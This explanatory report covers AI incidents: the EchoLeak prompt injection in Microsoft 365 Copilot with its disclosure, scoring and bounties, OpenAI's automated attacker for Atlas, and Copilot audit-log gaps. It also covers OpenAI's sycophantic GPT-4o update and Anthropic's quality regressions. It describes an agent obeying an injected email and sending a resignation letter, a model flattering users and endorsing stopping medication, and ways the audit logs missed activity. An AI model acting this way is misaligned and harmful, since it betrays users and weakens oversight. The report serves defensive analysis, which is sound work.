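Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the patch to May. Gruss counted five months in all and called that very long for a report of this kind. He said some of the delay arose because the flaw was new, and it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. The failed April fix also supports Microsoft's later advice to keep testing under varied conditions after each fix.

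Microsoft said that it had fixed the flaw before any customer was affected and that customers did not need to take any action. It did not explain in that statement how it had ruled out earlier thefts, nor did it mention the April attempt, which Gruss made public. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public record of the flaw, also listed no exploitation as of 14 June 2025. Gruss also has an interest, because Aim sells protection for AI agents. His remark that he would be "terrified" to deploy them therefore warrants some caution, although Microsoft accepted the finding itself.

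### Coordinated disclosure and CVE numbers

Aim followed coordinated disclosure and withheld its research until Microsoft had finished the fix, including the extra weeks after April. The delay protected Copilot's customers from attackers who might have copied the technique, but it also left other companies unaware of the weakness. Gruss thought that agents built on Salesforce's platform, among others, might share it, and he hoped that publication would alert their makers.

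CVE-2025-32711 is EchoLeak's identifier in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue of security flaws. Large software companies, including Microsoft, assign identifiers to flaws in their own products.

Cloud providers used to leave most of their flaws out of the catalogue because they made repairs on their own servers and saw little reason to tell customers, who had nothing to install. With *Toward greater transparency* (2024), Microsoft began to issue CVE numbers for critical cloud flaws whether or not customers had to act. The catalogue's revised rules encourage assigning a number if a flaw could do significant harm *or* if other people need to respond to it. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so EchoLeak might never have received a number under the old practice. Another Copilot flaw that could disclose information received one in October 2025, as recorded in GCVE's *CVE-2025-59252*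 (2025).

Each entry usually has a severity score from 0 to 10. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 (critical), and NIST gave it 7.5 (high). Both judged that the attack was easy, worked over the network, needed neither an account nor a click, and could expose highly confidential data. But Microsoft also judged that the damage spread beyond the flawed component and that an attacker could alter some data. Under the standard formula, the spread alone raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and the alteration raises it to 9.3. Whether damage has spread is hard to judge for an assistant that can read almost everything its user can, because it isn't obvious where the component ends.

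The catalogue's tools are also an awkward fit for a hosted product. In November 2026, an automated forecast listed by GCVE still put EchoLeak's chance of exploitation within 30 days at about 7%, higher than for 94% of flaws, even though Microsoft had replaced the vulnerable version of Copilot on its own servers more than a year earlier. Such a forecast makes sense for software that customers are slow to update.

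### Severity rules and bounties

Microsoft (2023) published its first severity rules for AI flaws so that outside researchers and its own engineers could discuss reports in the same terms. In the current rules, Microsoft grades a prompt injection by what an attacker can do with it. These are some of the ratings:

| What the flaw allows | Rating |
|---|---|
| Stealing another user's data, or taking privileged actions in their name, with no click | Critical |
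| The same, if the victim must click something | Important |
| Copying a confidential model by studying its answers | Critical |
| Extracting another user's confidential input | Important |
| Working out whether a confidential record was in the training data | Moderate |
| Extracting the system prompt | Not a vulnerability |
| Producing harmful or misleading content | In or out of scope, with no severity rating |

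A company that builds on these products should therefore assume that outsiders can read its system prompt, and should keep passwords and other secrets out of it.

The ratings help determine the bounties Microsoft pays people for reporting flaws. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the consumer version of Copilot, began in October 2023 and normally pays between $250 and $30,000. Microsoft ran a separate programme for Microsoft 365 Copilot from 17 February to 18 March 2026, open only to participants in Zero Day Quest, its live hacking event. This programme paid nothing for flaws rated below important. According to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*, the event covered cloud and AI products and produced nearly 700 reports and $2.3 million in awards.

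Prompt injection falls under inference manipulation, for which both programmes list a maximum award of $8,000. A critical command injection, the traditional attack in which a program runs an outsider's commands, can earn $20,000. EchoLeak's catalogue entry describes it as "AI command injection", so a similar discovery might qualify for either sum, depending on how Microsoft classified it. Microsoft pays the highest award a report qualifies for and can choose to pay more.

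Both programmes normally exclude leaked system prompts, injections that affect only the person who typed them, and cases where a model only appears to run code. At its discretion, Microsoft may also exclude any category of flaw for which it is already investigating a broad fix, which could cover a good deal of prompt injection. Some filtering is unavoidable, though. ITPro reports that bounty programmes are struggling with AI-written submissions, and that the maintainer of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, closed his programme after dozens of reports that showed no real flaw.

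### Flaws that do not fit the system

Aim could show Microsoft a specific data theft from a product that Microsoft owned and could repair centrally. The wrong dose from the fictional pharmacy's chatbot would be harder to report. It is a content problem, so under Microsoft's rules it would have no severity rating and normally earn no bounty. It also appears in only one answer in 200, and the bounty rules require a flaw to be reproducible. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes more generally that AI flaws often exploit probabilistic systems and fall outside traditional threat models, which makes them harder to classify, report and even fix.

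It can also be unclear who should receive the report. Microsoft's consumer programme tells researchers to send flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, but outside researchers may be unable to tell whether a flaw is in the model or in Microsoft's software around it. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on other companies' models, and a private report to the first company doesn't alert the others.

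*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre of MIT and more than 30 other researchers, proposes a system for such cases. According to Stanford HAI, outsiders would have a recognised way to report flaws in general-purpose AI, and developers would report what they had done about them. The proposal includes a standard report form and a "safe harbour", a promise that testers who follow agreed rules will not face legal action or lose their accounts. It also calls for coordinated disclosure across companies, because flaws can transfer from one system to another. HackerOne supports the plan, but it runs disclosure programmes for other companies and would stand to gain business.

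Sharing reports widely makes it more likely that an unrepaired jailbreak will leak. The proposal makes most sense for flaws that several companies probably share. For a flaw like EchoLeak, which depended on the details of one product, it seems safer to report privately to the product's owner first and warn others once the flaw is repaired.

Longpre and others have since built part of the system. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, introduce FLARE-AI, which takes a single report about any general-purpose model and routes it to everyone who needs to see it. At its release in July 2026, it delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. A month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, wrote that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell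 companies about jailbreaks. They add that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, so better reporting could make a real difference.

### How OpenAI attacks its own browser agent

Soon after OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025, users posted prompt injections that worked on it, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI already offered a "logged-out mode", in which the agent works without access to the user's accounts, and a "Watch Mode" to keep users attentive on sensitive sites. It also said it had built systems to detect and block attack campaigns quickly.

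On 22 December the company described how it searches for new attacks itself. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) sets out a loop that works roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI trains a language model to act as the attacker. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and a reward strengthens whatever led to success.
2. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which plays out how the browser agent would behave on encountering it.
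3. The simulator returns a full trace of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses the trace to revise the draft, and repeats the process several times before settling on a final attack.
4. When the attacker finds a new class of successful attack, OpenAI trains updated versions of the agent to ignore it, giving priority to attacks that still work.
5. Engineers study the same traces for weaknesses outside the model, such as gaps in monitoring or in the safety instructions that the agent receives.
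6. OpenAI releases the new model and safeguards to users, and the search continues against the updated agent.

OpenAI goes further than Microsoft did with PyRIT by training the attacker on the results of its attacks, so the attacker should improve from one to the next. Reinforcement learning suits this task because it doesn't need feedback at every step, and an attack may succeed only at the end of a long sequence, such as when the agent sends money to the wrong person.

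In OpenAI's published example, an attacker placed a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated its instructions as authoritative, and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. It never wrote the out-of-office reply. The attack could do harm without private data leaving the company, so preventing the agent from sending data outside, which would remove one element of Willison's trifecta, would not have been enough.

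OpenAI's agents are supposed to ask for confirmation before consequential actions such as sending an email. It is unclear from the written account of the example whether the agent asked, or why this step didn't stop the letter from being sent.

OpenAI reports that its attacker can steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. The attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports. By the time of the post, OpenAI had rolled out a retrained agent to all Atlas users. OpenAI can also copy techniques it sees real attackers use and feed them into the loop.

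This is good evidence that automated search finds attacks that people miss. There is much less evidence about how much the update protected users. OpenAI gives no success rate for the attacks before or after retraining, and doesn't report whether the new agent ignores legitimate instructions more often. As with Phi-3, a test with attacks not used in the retraining would be more convincing.

OpenAI's attacker had a large advantage over Aim. Aim's researchers needed three months to work out how Copilot behaved, while OpenAI could show its attacker the agent's private reasoning, which it hides from outsiders. An internal team can also pass a discovery straight to the people who train the model. OpenAI doesn't say when it found the resignation attack or how long the fix took, so its speed can't be compared with Microsoft's five months.

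Outside researchers give the public information that an internal programme doesn't. Aim's report led to a public CVE record, a severity score that NIST could dispute, and an account of a failed fix that Microsoft had not mentioned. OpenAI chose what to publish about its own discovery, and its post gives no CVE number. Both outside research and internal testing seem worth having, especially since people outside OpenAI found working injections against Atlas within days of its launch.

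### What OpenAI expects to remain unsolved

OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and other tricks played on people online, and doubts that anyone will ever fully solve the problem. It says firm guarantees are difficult and expects to work on the problem for years. Like Microsoft's red team, it aims to make attacks more difficult and expensive.

*OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) reports that outside experts described the risks as "a feature not a bug". An agent is useful because it reads whatever it finds and acts on it, and attackers exploit the same behavior. Gruss is somewhat more hopeful about a redesign. If researchers can build a capable model that reliably separates instructions from data, prompt injection may become as manageable as database attacks. Otherwise, the comparison with scams is probably right, and companies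 will have to limit what an agent can reach and how much harm it can do.

OpenAI advises users to choose logged-out mode whenever a task doesn't need an account, to make narrow requests rather than broad ones such as telling the agent to deal with all their email, and to read each confirmation carefully. Logged-out mode is probably the strongest of these protections, because the agent can't misuse an account it isn't signed in to, but it rules out many of the tasks people want an agent for. Confirmations are weaker because a user who has approved 50 harmless actions may not read the 51st.

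### Reconstructing what an assistant read and did

If some attacks will always succeed, responders need records of what the assistant did. Microsoft (2026) published a playbook in June 2026 for investigating Microsoft 365 Copilot and its Azure AI services, which companies use to build their own AI applications. Investigators first establish who used the assistant, when, and through which service. They then check what it read and what data it may have exposed. They weigh the alerts only after these steps, because alerts are easier to interpret once the surrounding activity is clear.

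Different records answer different questions. Putting together the description of the playbook by TechInformed and the documentation from Microsoft, the main ones are:

| Question | Where an investigator looks |
|---|---|
| Who used Copilot, when and in which application? | The audit log in Purview, Microsoft's compliance product |
| Which files, emails or other items did it read? | The list of accessed resources in the same audit records |
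| What did the user type, and what did Copilot answer? | Purview's separate tools for legal searches and AI data security |
| Did a filter suspect an attack? | The jailbreak flag in the Copilot records, or alerts from Defender, Microsoft's threat-detection product |
| Did someone use credentials that a model had revealed? | Azure's records of key listings and deployment changes, within an hour of the alert |
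| Which agents exist, and what tools can they use? | Defender's search queries for agents |

If a company suspects an attack like EchoLeak, an investigator could search the audit records for an interaction in which Copilot read both an email from an unknown sender and confidential files unrelated to the employee's work. This would show what the attacker might have reached, but not what left the company, because the audit log doesn't store the full text of prompts and answers. Microsoft describes this as a known gap and sends investigators to a separate Purview tool for the full conversation. Investigators would probably also need network records to see whether a request went to the attacker's server.

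The audit records include a field that shows whether the system detected a possible jailbreak. The playbook treats a positive value as a signal to investigate, because it doesn't confirm an attack. One reason for caution is that real attacks are presumably rare in most offices, so false alarms can outnumber them. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 out of a million interactions are attacks, and that a detector catches 90 of them but also flags 0.1% of the innocent ones. It will raise about 1,090 flags, of which only about 8% are real. A flag may also come from a company's own security tests, or from an attempt that a filter blocked. Similarly, more than 50 Copilot events from one user in an hour is worth checking, but an automated workflow can easily produce that many.

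An interaction that wasn't flagged may still have contained an injection. EchoLeak evaded Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions, so an investigator who looked only at flagged interactions could have missed it. That is a good reason to begin an investigation with what the assistant read.

Agents are harder to investigate because some can call outside tools, so the trail continues in other companies' systems. Others don't check who is using them, so the records may not identify the person responsible. The playbook also assumes that a company has already paid for several Microsoft security products and set them up. For Atlas, OpenAI's post mentions monitoring but doesn't describe what records a user could consult after an attack.

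Even a well-prepared company depends on complete logs, and Microsoft's have had gaps. In 2025 the security researcher Zack Korman found that Copilot could read a file without leaving the usual audit log entry. Microsoft fixed the flaw on 17 August and rated it important, but assigned no CVE number and decided not to notify customers, according to Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion*. Microsoft had promised CVE numbers for cloud flaws rated critical, one grade higher. heise online's *AI assistant* adds that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had pointed out the logging errors at a conference a year earlier. Companies may have relied on incomplete logs for months, and those Microsoft never told had no reason to recheck old investigations.

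A similar problem affected Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that for at least four weeks in August and September 2025 the product failed to log certain administrative actions, including changes to how agents were shared and how they checked users' identities. Microsoft restored the logging by 5 October. Datadog later noticed that two of the four kinds of event it had reported were again sometimes missing from the logs, and this was still happening in March 2026.

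## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the chatbot praised almost anything they told it, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. This was the same general kind of product failure as the fictional pharmacy's wrong doses, since nobody had attacked ChatGPT and its servers were working normally.

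Researchers had known for years about this fault, which they call sycophancy. A sycophantic model flatters its users or agrees with them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment in which simply asking models whether they were sure made them change their answers on 46% of classification tasks, averaged over ten models. Willison (2025) relayed a case in which ChatGPT, after the April update, called a plan to sell excrement on a stick "genius". More dangerously, it endorsed one user's decision to stop taking medication, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former US government technology officials.

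Most of what the public knows about the causes comes from OpenAI's postmortem of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, and its article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), adds details that the company had left out.

### The checks before launch

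OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year before the incident. For each update, engineers test many small changes separately, combine them into one model and put that model through a review. The review had four main parts:

| Check | What it involves | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of test questions on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
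| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Some testers felt that something was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly tests of whether a malicious user can get harmful help, plus questions on suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| A/B tests | A small group of users gets the new version, and OpenAI compares their ratings and usage with those of other users | Users liked it |

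The safety evaluations could block a launch. OpenAI also measured hallucination (invented facts) and deception, but mostly to track its progress. None of the deployment evaluations measured sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made that research part of the release process.

OpenAI reserved red teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new kinds of product. An ordinary red team might have missed the fault anyway, because the users at risk were not trying to get anything harmful out of the model. Microsoft's red team had complained a few months earlier that safety research neglected such users.

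### How user ratings weakened the check on flattery

OpenAI shapes a model's manner partly through reinforcement learning, using reward signals that rate its answers on criteria such as correctness, safety, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. In the simplest version, the total reward is a weighted sum, *R* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*r*<sub>2</sub> + …, where each *r* is a rating and each *w* is its weight. OpenAI has not published its actual formula.

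The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how two changes can favor flattery together when neither does alone. Suppose the primary signal rates a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users rate them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight *w* and the primary signal has weight 1 − *w*, the frank answer leads by 0.2 − 0.6*w*, so the flattering answer scores higher once *w* exceeds one third. Raising *w* from 0 to 0.2 leaves the frank answer ahead, as does a second change of the same size tested alone. If both changes go into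 one model, *w* is 0.4 and the flattering answer scores higher.

OpenAI gives a similar explanation, though without numbers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but each may have contributed to the sycophancy when the company combined them. The other changes concerned memory and fresher training data. Memory of earlier chats made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams that examined the update concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. That is plausible, but OpenAI called its own findings an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the new signal.

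### From rollout to rollback

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Chief executive Sam Altman receives odd emails from users about extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT and asks staff to look into them |
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout is complete |
| 26–27 April | OpenAI watches early usage, user feedback and internal signals |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | OpenAI changes the system prompt |
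| Monday 28 April | A full rollback begins and takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Free users have the older version, paying users follow, and OpenAI publishes a first explanation |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes the postmortem |

Users were the first to notice the problem, or at least the most vocal about it. OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress. The company could react quickly to faults that its software could detect. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in June 2025 it withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, after less than a week because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. A warm reply that praises a bad idea would probably not trigger such a flag.

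A slower rollout might not have helped much, because OpenAI had already released the model to a small group in the A/B test, and that group liked it.

OpenAI changed the system prompt first because it could do so in one evening, whereas it needed about a day to replace the model without destabilising a service that 500 million people used every week. The prompt may also have contributed to the problem. Aidan McLaughlin, who designed models at OpenAI, said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Willison suspected an instruction to match the user's "vibe", though OpenAI had not confirmed this.

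A prompt doesn't change what a model has learned in training. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, suggested during the incident that sycophancy learned in training could not be switched off like a feature (The Decoder, 2025). OpenAI likewise wrote in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on a later model, that system prompts are easy to modify but have less effect than further training.

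More recent measurements suggest that a prompt can still greatly reduce sycophancy, but can also make a model respond worse to users' feelings. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, had a simulated user pressure eight current models over ten-turn conversations. GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, gave in or flattered in 27.4% of 390 scenarios. When the system prompt told it to prioritise accuracy, the figure fell to 3.1%. But in another 110 scenarios, which tested whether the model responded properly to the user's feelings, the same instruction raised failures from 0.9% to 15.5%. A prompt that asked for both warmth and accuracy reduced sycophancy to 8.2% without making the model colder, but the researchers had tuned it against their own scoring rules. A team working late on a Sunday has little time for such tuning, and a hurried edit can do harm of its own, as prompt changes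 to xAI's chatbot Grok have shown.

The rollback went further because it replaced the trained model, but it also discarded whatever was good in the update. The version OpenAI restored, released in late March, was sycophantic too. Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI stopped at the March version because going back further would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding.

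Neither step could help people who had already acted on bad advice. Georgetown Law asked how OpenAI had informed these people and found no answer. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases extend well beyond the few days of the April update, so the update alone can't explain them, but they suggest that returning to the March version was not enough.

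### Why the favourable numbers won

OpenAI called the winning candidate HH internally. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought it pushed too hard to prolong conversations and gave too much praise.

OpenAI describes this warning more mildly in its postmortem, saying that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy in hands-on testing and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the warning was more specific than the postmortem suggests.

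OpenAI described the decision to release the update as a choice between positive test results and the subjective impressions of a few expert testers. It went with the test results, which it later called "the wrong call". Willison (2025) considers the biggest mistake to be letting the automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers.

The two kinds of favourable evidence were also weaker than they seemed. The offline evaluations did not measure sycophancy. The A/B test measured whether users liked the model, and training had just rewarded the model for answers that users liked. A flattering model should do well on such a test, so its success was little evidence about whether it flattered too much. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in 2023, called sycophancy the inevitable result of shaping a model's personality with A/B tests, VentureBeat reported. "Inevitable" seems too strong,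 because a company can measure flattery separately and refuse to release a model that flatters too much.

OpenAI had good reason to test for sycophancy before April. Its Model Spec already included an instruction not to be sycophantic, and the company admitted in its postmortem that staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Anthropic had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and public test sets existed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that OpenAI had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from those the company wanted. In a later essay, Adler wrote that OpenAI should definitely have had tests for sycophancy, but he also wondered what they would have shown.

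A Georgetown Law brief links the failure to cuts in OpenAI's safety staff and testing time over the previous year. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but there is no direct evidence that the cuts caused this failure. The brief's questions about accountability are harder to dismiss because OpenAI has not said who approved the launch or what score a model needed. A blameless postmortem can omit names and still give the role of the person who decides and the standard they apply.

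### Rules that would have blocked the launch

The simplest rule is to let expert testers veto an update, which would have stopped HH. But a veto could also block sound updates. Suppose a company prepares 20 updates a year, two of them seriously flawed, and testers object to both flawed ones and a quarter of the sound ones. On average, 4.5 of their 6.5 objections would be false alarms. If every objection cancels an update, the company loses a quarter of its sound updates. If an objection only holds the update for three days while someone tests the complaint, the false alarms add about two weeks of delay in total. These numbers are hypothetical, but the difference between cancelling and holding an update would be large under most assumptions.

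A second rule would block any model that scores too badly on a sycophancy test. Requiring a model to be no worse than the previous version might have caught HH, but it would have made the March version's level of flattery the accepted baseline, and several small increases could pass one after another. An absolute limit avoids this, though someone has to choose it.

Each test that can block a launch also adds false alarms. After the incident, OpenAI named hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as behaviour issues that could block a launch. If it had one test for each, and each wrongly failed a sound model 5% of the time, about 19% of sound updates (1 − 0.95<sup>4</sup>) would fail at least one test, assuming the tests' errors were independent. Looser limits would reduce false alarms but let more small declines through. Anthropic later faced this difficulty when the quality of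 its models' answers fell.

The tests may also measure the wrong thing. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* points to evidence that models score quite differently when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion, and that researchers often use automated judges without checking them against human opinion. Pulipaka and colleagues object that some tests count any sympathy as a failure, which could lead a company to make its models cold and dismissive. They also found that 94% of the sycophancy failures came after the model's first reply, so a test that stopped there would have missed them.

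Given these weaknesses, a temporary hold seems the best rule for a case like April's. Under that rule, the testers' unease would have been enough to delay HH, and a few days of targeted testing might have let OpenAI measure what the testers had only vaguely noticed. The delay would have done OpenAI little harm, since the update was not fixing anything urgent.

OpenAI promised to block launches based on indirect measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B tests looked good, but it set no threshold, which leaves it discretion over what to release. Its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the Instant model did slightly worse than its immediate predecessor on emotional reliance, both in offline tests and in early A/B tests. OpenAI released the model anyway, noting that the A/B result was uncertain and that the model still did better than an older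 version from August.

OpenAI also launched the next year's model despite a measured decline. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the share of replies that complied with the policy on emotional reliance fell from 99.5% to 96.3% in simulated conversations. OpenAI judged the drop not statistically significant and saw no increase in bad replies during online tests. Both launch decisions may have been right, though a rule against any measured decline would have prevented them.

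### What became of the promises

The company explained itself twice. The first post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised better training and more testing. It did not mention the testers' doubts or the missing evaluation. Willison called it "relatively thin", and then compared the second, fuller account to a good outage postmortem. Between them, the two posts contain these main promises:

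| Promise | What happened later |
|---|---|
| Treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch | OpenAI added mental health and emotional reliance to its safety review before launch. It has not named a launch that they blocked in the system cards discussed here |
| Add an opt-in "alpha" test before some launches | The release notes up to August 2026 mention no such phase |
| Give spot checks more weight | Outsiders can't tell |
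| Improve evaluations and A/B tests | OpenAI published sycophancy scores for GPT-5 and later began testing with simulated users |
| Announce even subtle changes, with known limitations | Partly kept |
| Give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction | OpenAI has published no details that would let outsiders check |
| Let users choose a personality | Available by late 2025 |
| Use broader public feedback | Public input contributed to the September 2025 Model Spec |

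OpenAI's work on sycophancy went furthest with GPT-5, in August 2025. The company scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training, so flattery now counted directly against an answer. On a fixed set of test messages, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The A/B results are more persuasive because they come from real conversations, while the test scores may partly reflect training towards a similar test. OpenAI ran both measurements itself, and in July 2025 Georgetown Law could find no independent verification of the company's earlier fixes.

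In October 2025, OpenAI updated the model again after working with more than 170 mental health experts, and created evaluations for emotional reliance and signs of psychosis or mania. These problems overlap with sycophancy but are not the same, since a model can avoid encouraging delusions and still tell someone that a weak business plan is excellent. The May 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 Instant has no separate sycophancy score.

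OpenAI's record of announcing model changes is mixed. Its April 2025 release note mentioned only "subtle changes" to how the model responded. Since then the company has announced quite small adjustments, including a new system prompt for GPT-5.2's personality and the removal of teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…". It listed known limitations for a voice update in June 2025, but its later notes on tone changes mostly describe improvements.

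When OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026, the release note discussed readability and pacing but did not mention sycophancy. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*, one of the company's research leads wrote on social media that the new version was also better on sycophancy. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) says that the updated model offers a correction when simply agreeing would not be useful. It gives figures for factual errors but none for sycophancy.

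Pulipaka and colleagues provide a more independent check. Under their ordinary prompt, the eight models failed between 26.2% and 64.4% of the sycophancy scenarios. GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4%, close to the best result. The researchers chose scenarios that were likely to provoke failures, so this figure doesn't estimate how often Astra flatters people in everyday chats. It also can't be compared with the scores OpenAI published for GPT-5. But it shows that a leading OpenAI model still gives way fairly often when a user keeps pushing.

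Many users want the warmth, which is part of the difficulty. Some found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. When OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, some users protested and tried to build their own versions of it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February.

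## Two Anthropic postmortems on falling answer quality

ChatGPT became more flattering after OpenAI retrained its model. Anthropic's customers complained in August 2025, and again in March and April 2026, that its Claude models had become worse, although Anthropic had not retrained the models in use. Many of these customers were right, because engineers had changed the software that runs the models, or the software around them, in ways that made the answers worse. A regression is a change that makes a working product worse. These regressions were silent because the servers kept replying as usual, which gave ordinary alarms nothing to detect.

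*A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published on 17 September 2025, covers three faults in the company's servers. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, covers three more faults in and around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

| Fault | Start | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Requests go to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September, reaching Anthropic's own platforms and Google's by 16 September and Amazon's later |
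| Corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 28 August for the Opus models, 2 September for Sonnet 4 |
| Compiler fault | 25 or 26 August 2025 (Anthropic gives both dates) | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April for business customers, 22 April for individual subscribers |
| Caching bug that deletes earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April |
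| Limit on answer length | 16 April 2026 | 20 April |

### Requests sent to the wrong servers

Anthropic sells Claude directly and through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, and runs it on three makes of chip. Customers are supposed to get equally good answers wherever they buy Claude and whichever chip it runs on.

On 5 August 2025, some requests to Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model began going to servers set up for a much longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Short requests got worse answers there. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over servers. The share then grew, reaching 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The share of misrouted requests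 never exceeded 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

Small chances add up over many requests, as they do for an attacker who keeps trying. At a rate of 0.8%, a user who sends 50 independent requests has about a 33% chance of encountering the fault at least once. Most affected users would see one bad answer and perhaps dismiss it.

Anthropic's routing was "sticky", however, so once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-ups were likely to go there too. Suppose the 50 requests are five conversations of ten messages, and each conversation stays on one server. The user then has only five chances of being sent to the wrong server, so the probability of meeting the fault falls to about 4%, but an affected user gets ten bad answers in a row. Sticky routing leaves the average at 0.4 bad answers per user but concentrates them on a few people, who will complain loudly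 while almost everyone else reports that Claude is working normally.

### Stray characters and a hidden compiler fault

The second fault was easier to recognise. On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured some servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The model then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (words or pieces of words) that should almost never appear. An answer to an English question might contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code might contain obvious syntax errors.

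In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison quotes a notice in which Anthropic admitted that Opus 4.1 had been degraded for 56.5 hours, until early on 28 August. The company blamed new server software, which it had already rolled back for Opus 4.1. The dates match those of the corrupted output, so this was apparently the same fault. Sonnet 4, however, kept producing corrupted answers until 2 September.

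The third fault, which had a longer history, came from a mismatch in numerical precision. To write each token, Claude calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one at random from the likely ones. It stores these probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the chip works naturally in a more precise 32-bit format. The compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, sometimes converts a calculation to 32 bits to save time. Probabilities such as 0.412 and 0.413 are equal in the 16-bit format but different in the 32-bit one, so parts of the program sometimes identified different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token could be excluded from the choices.

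Anthropic noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers believed they had found the root cause, so they rewrote the code and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together.

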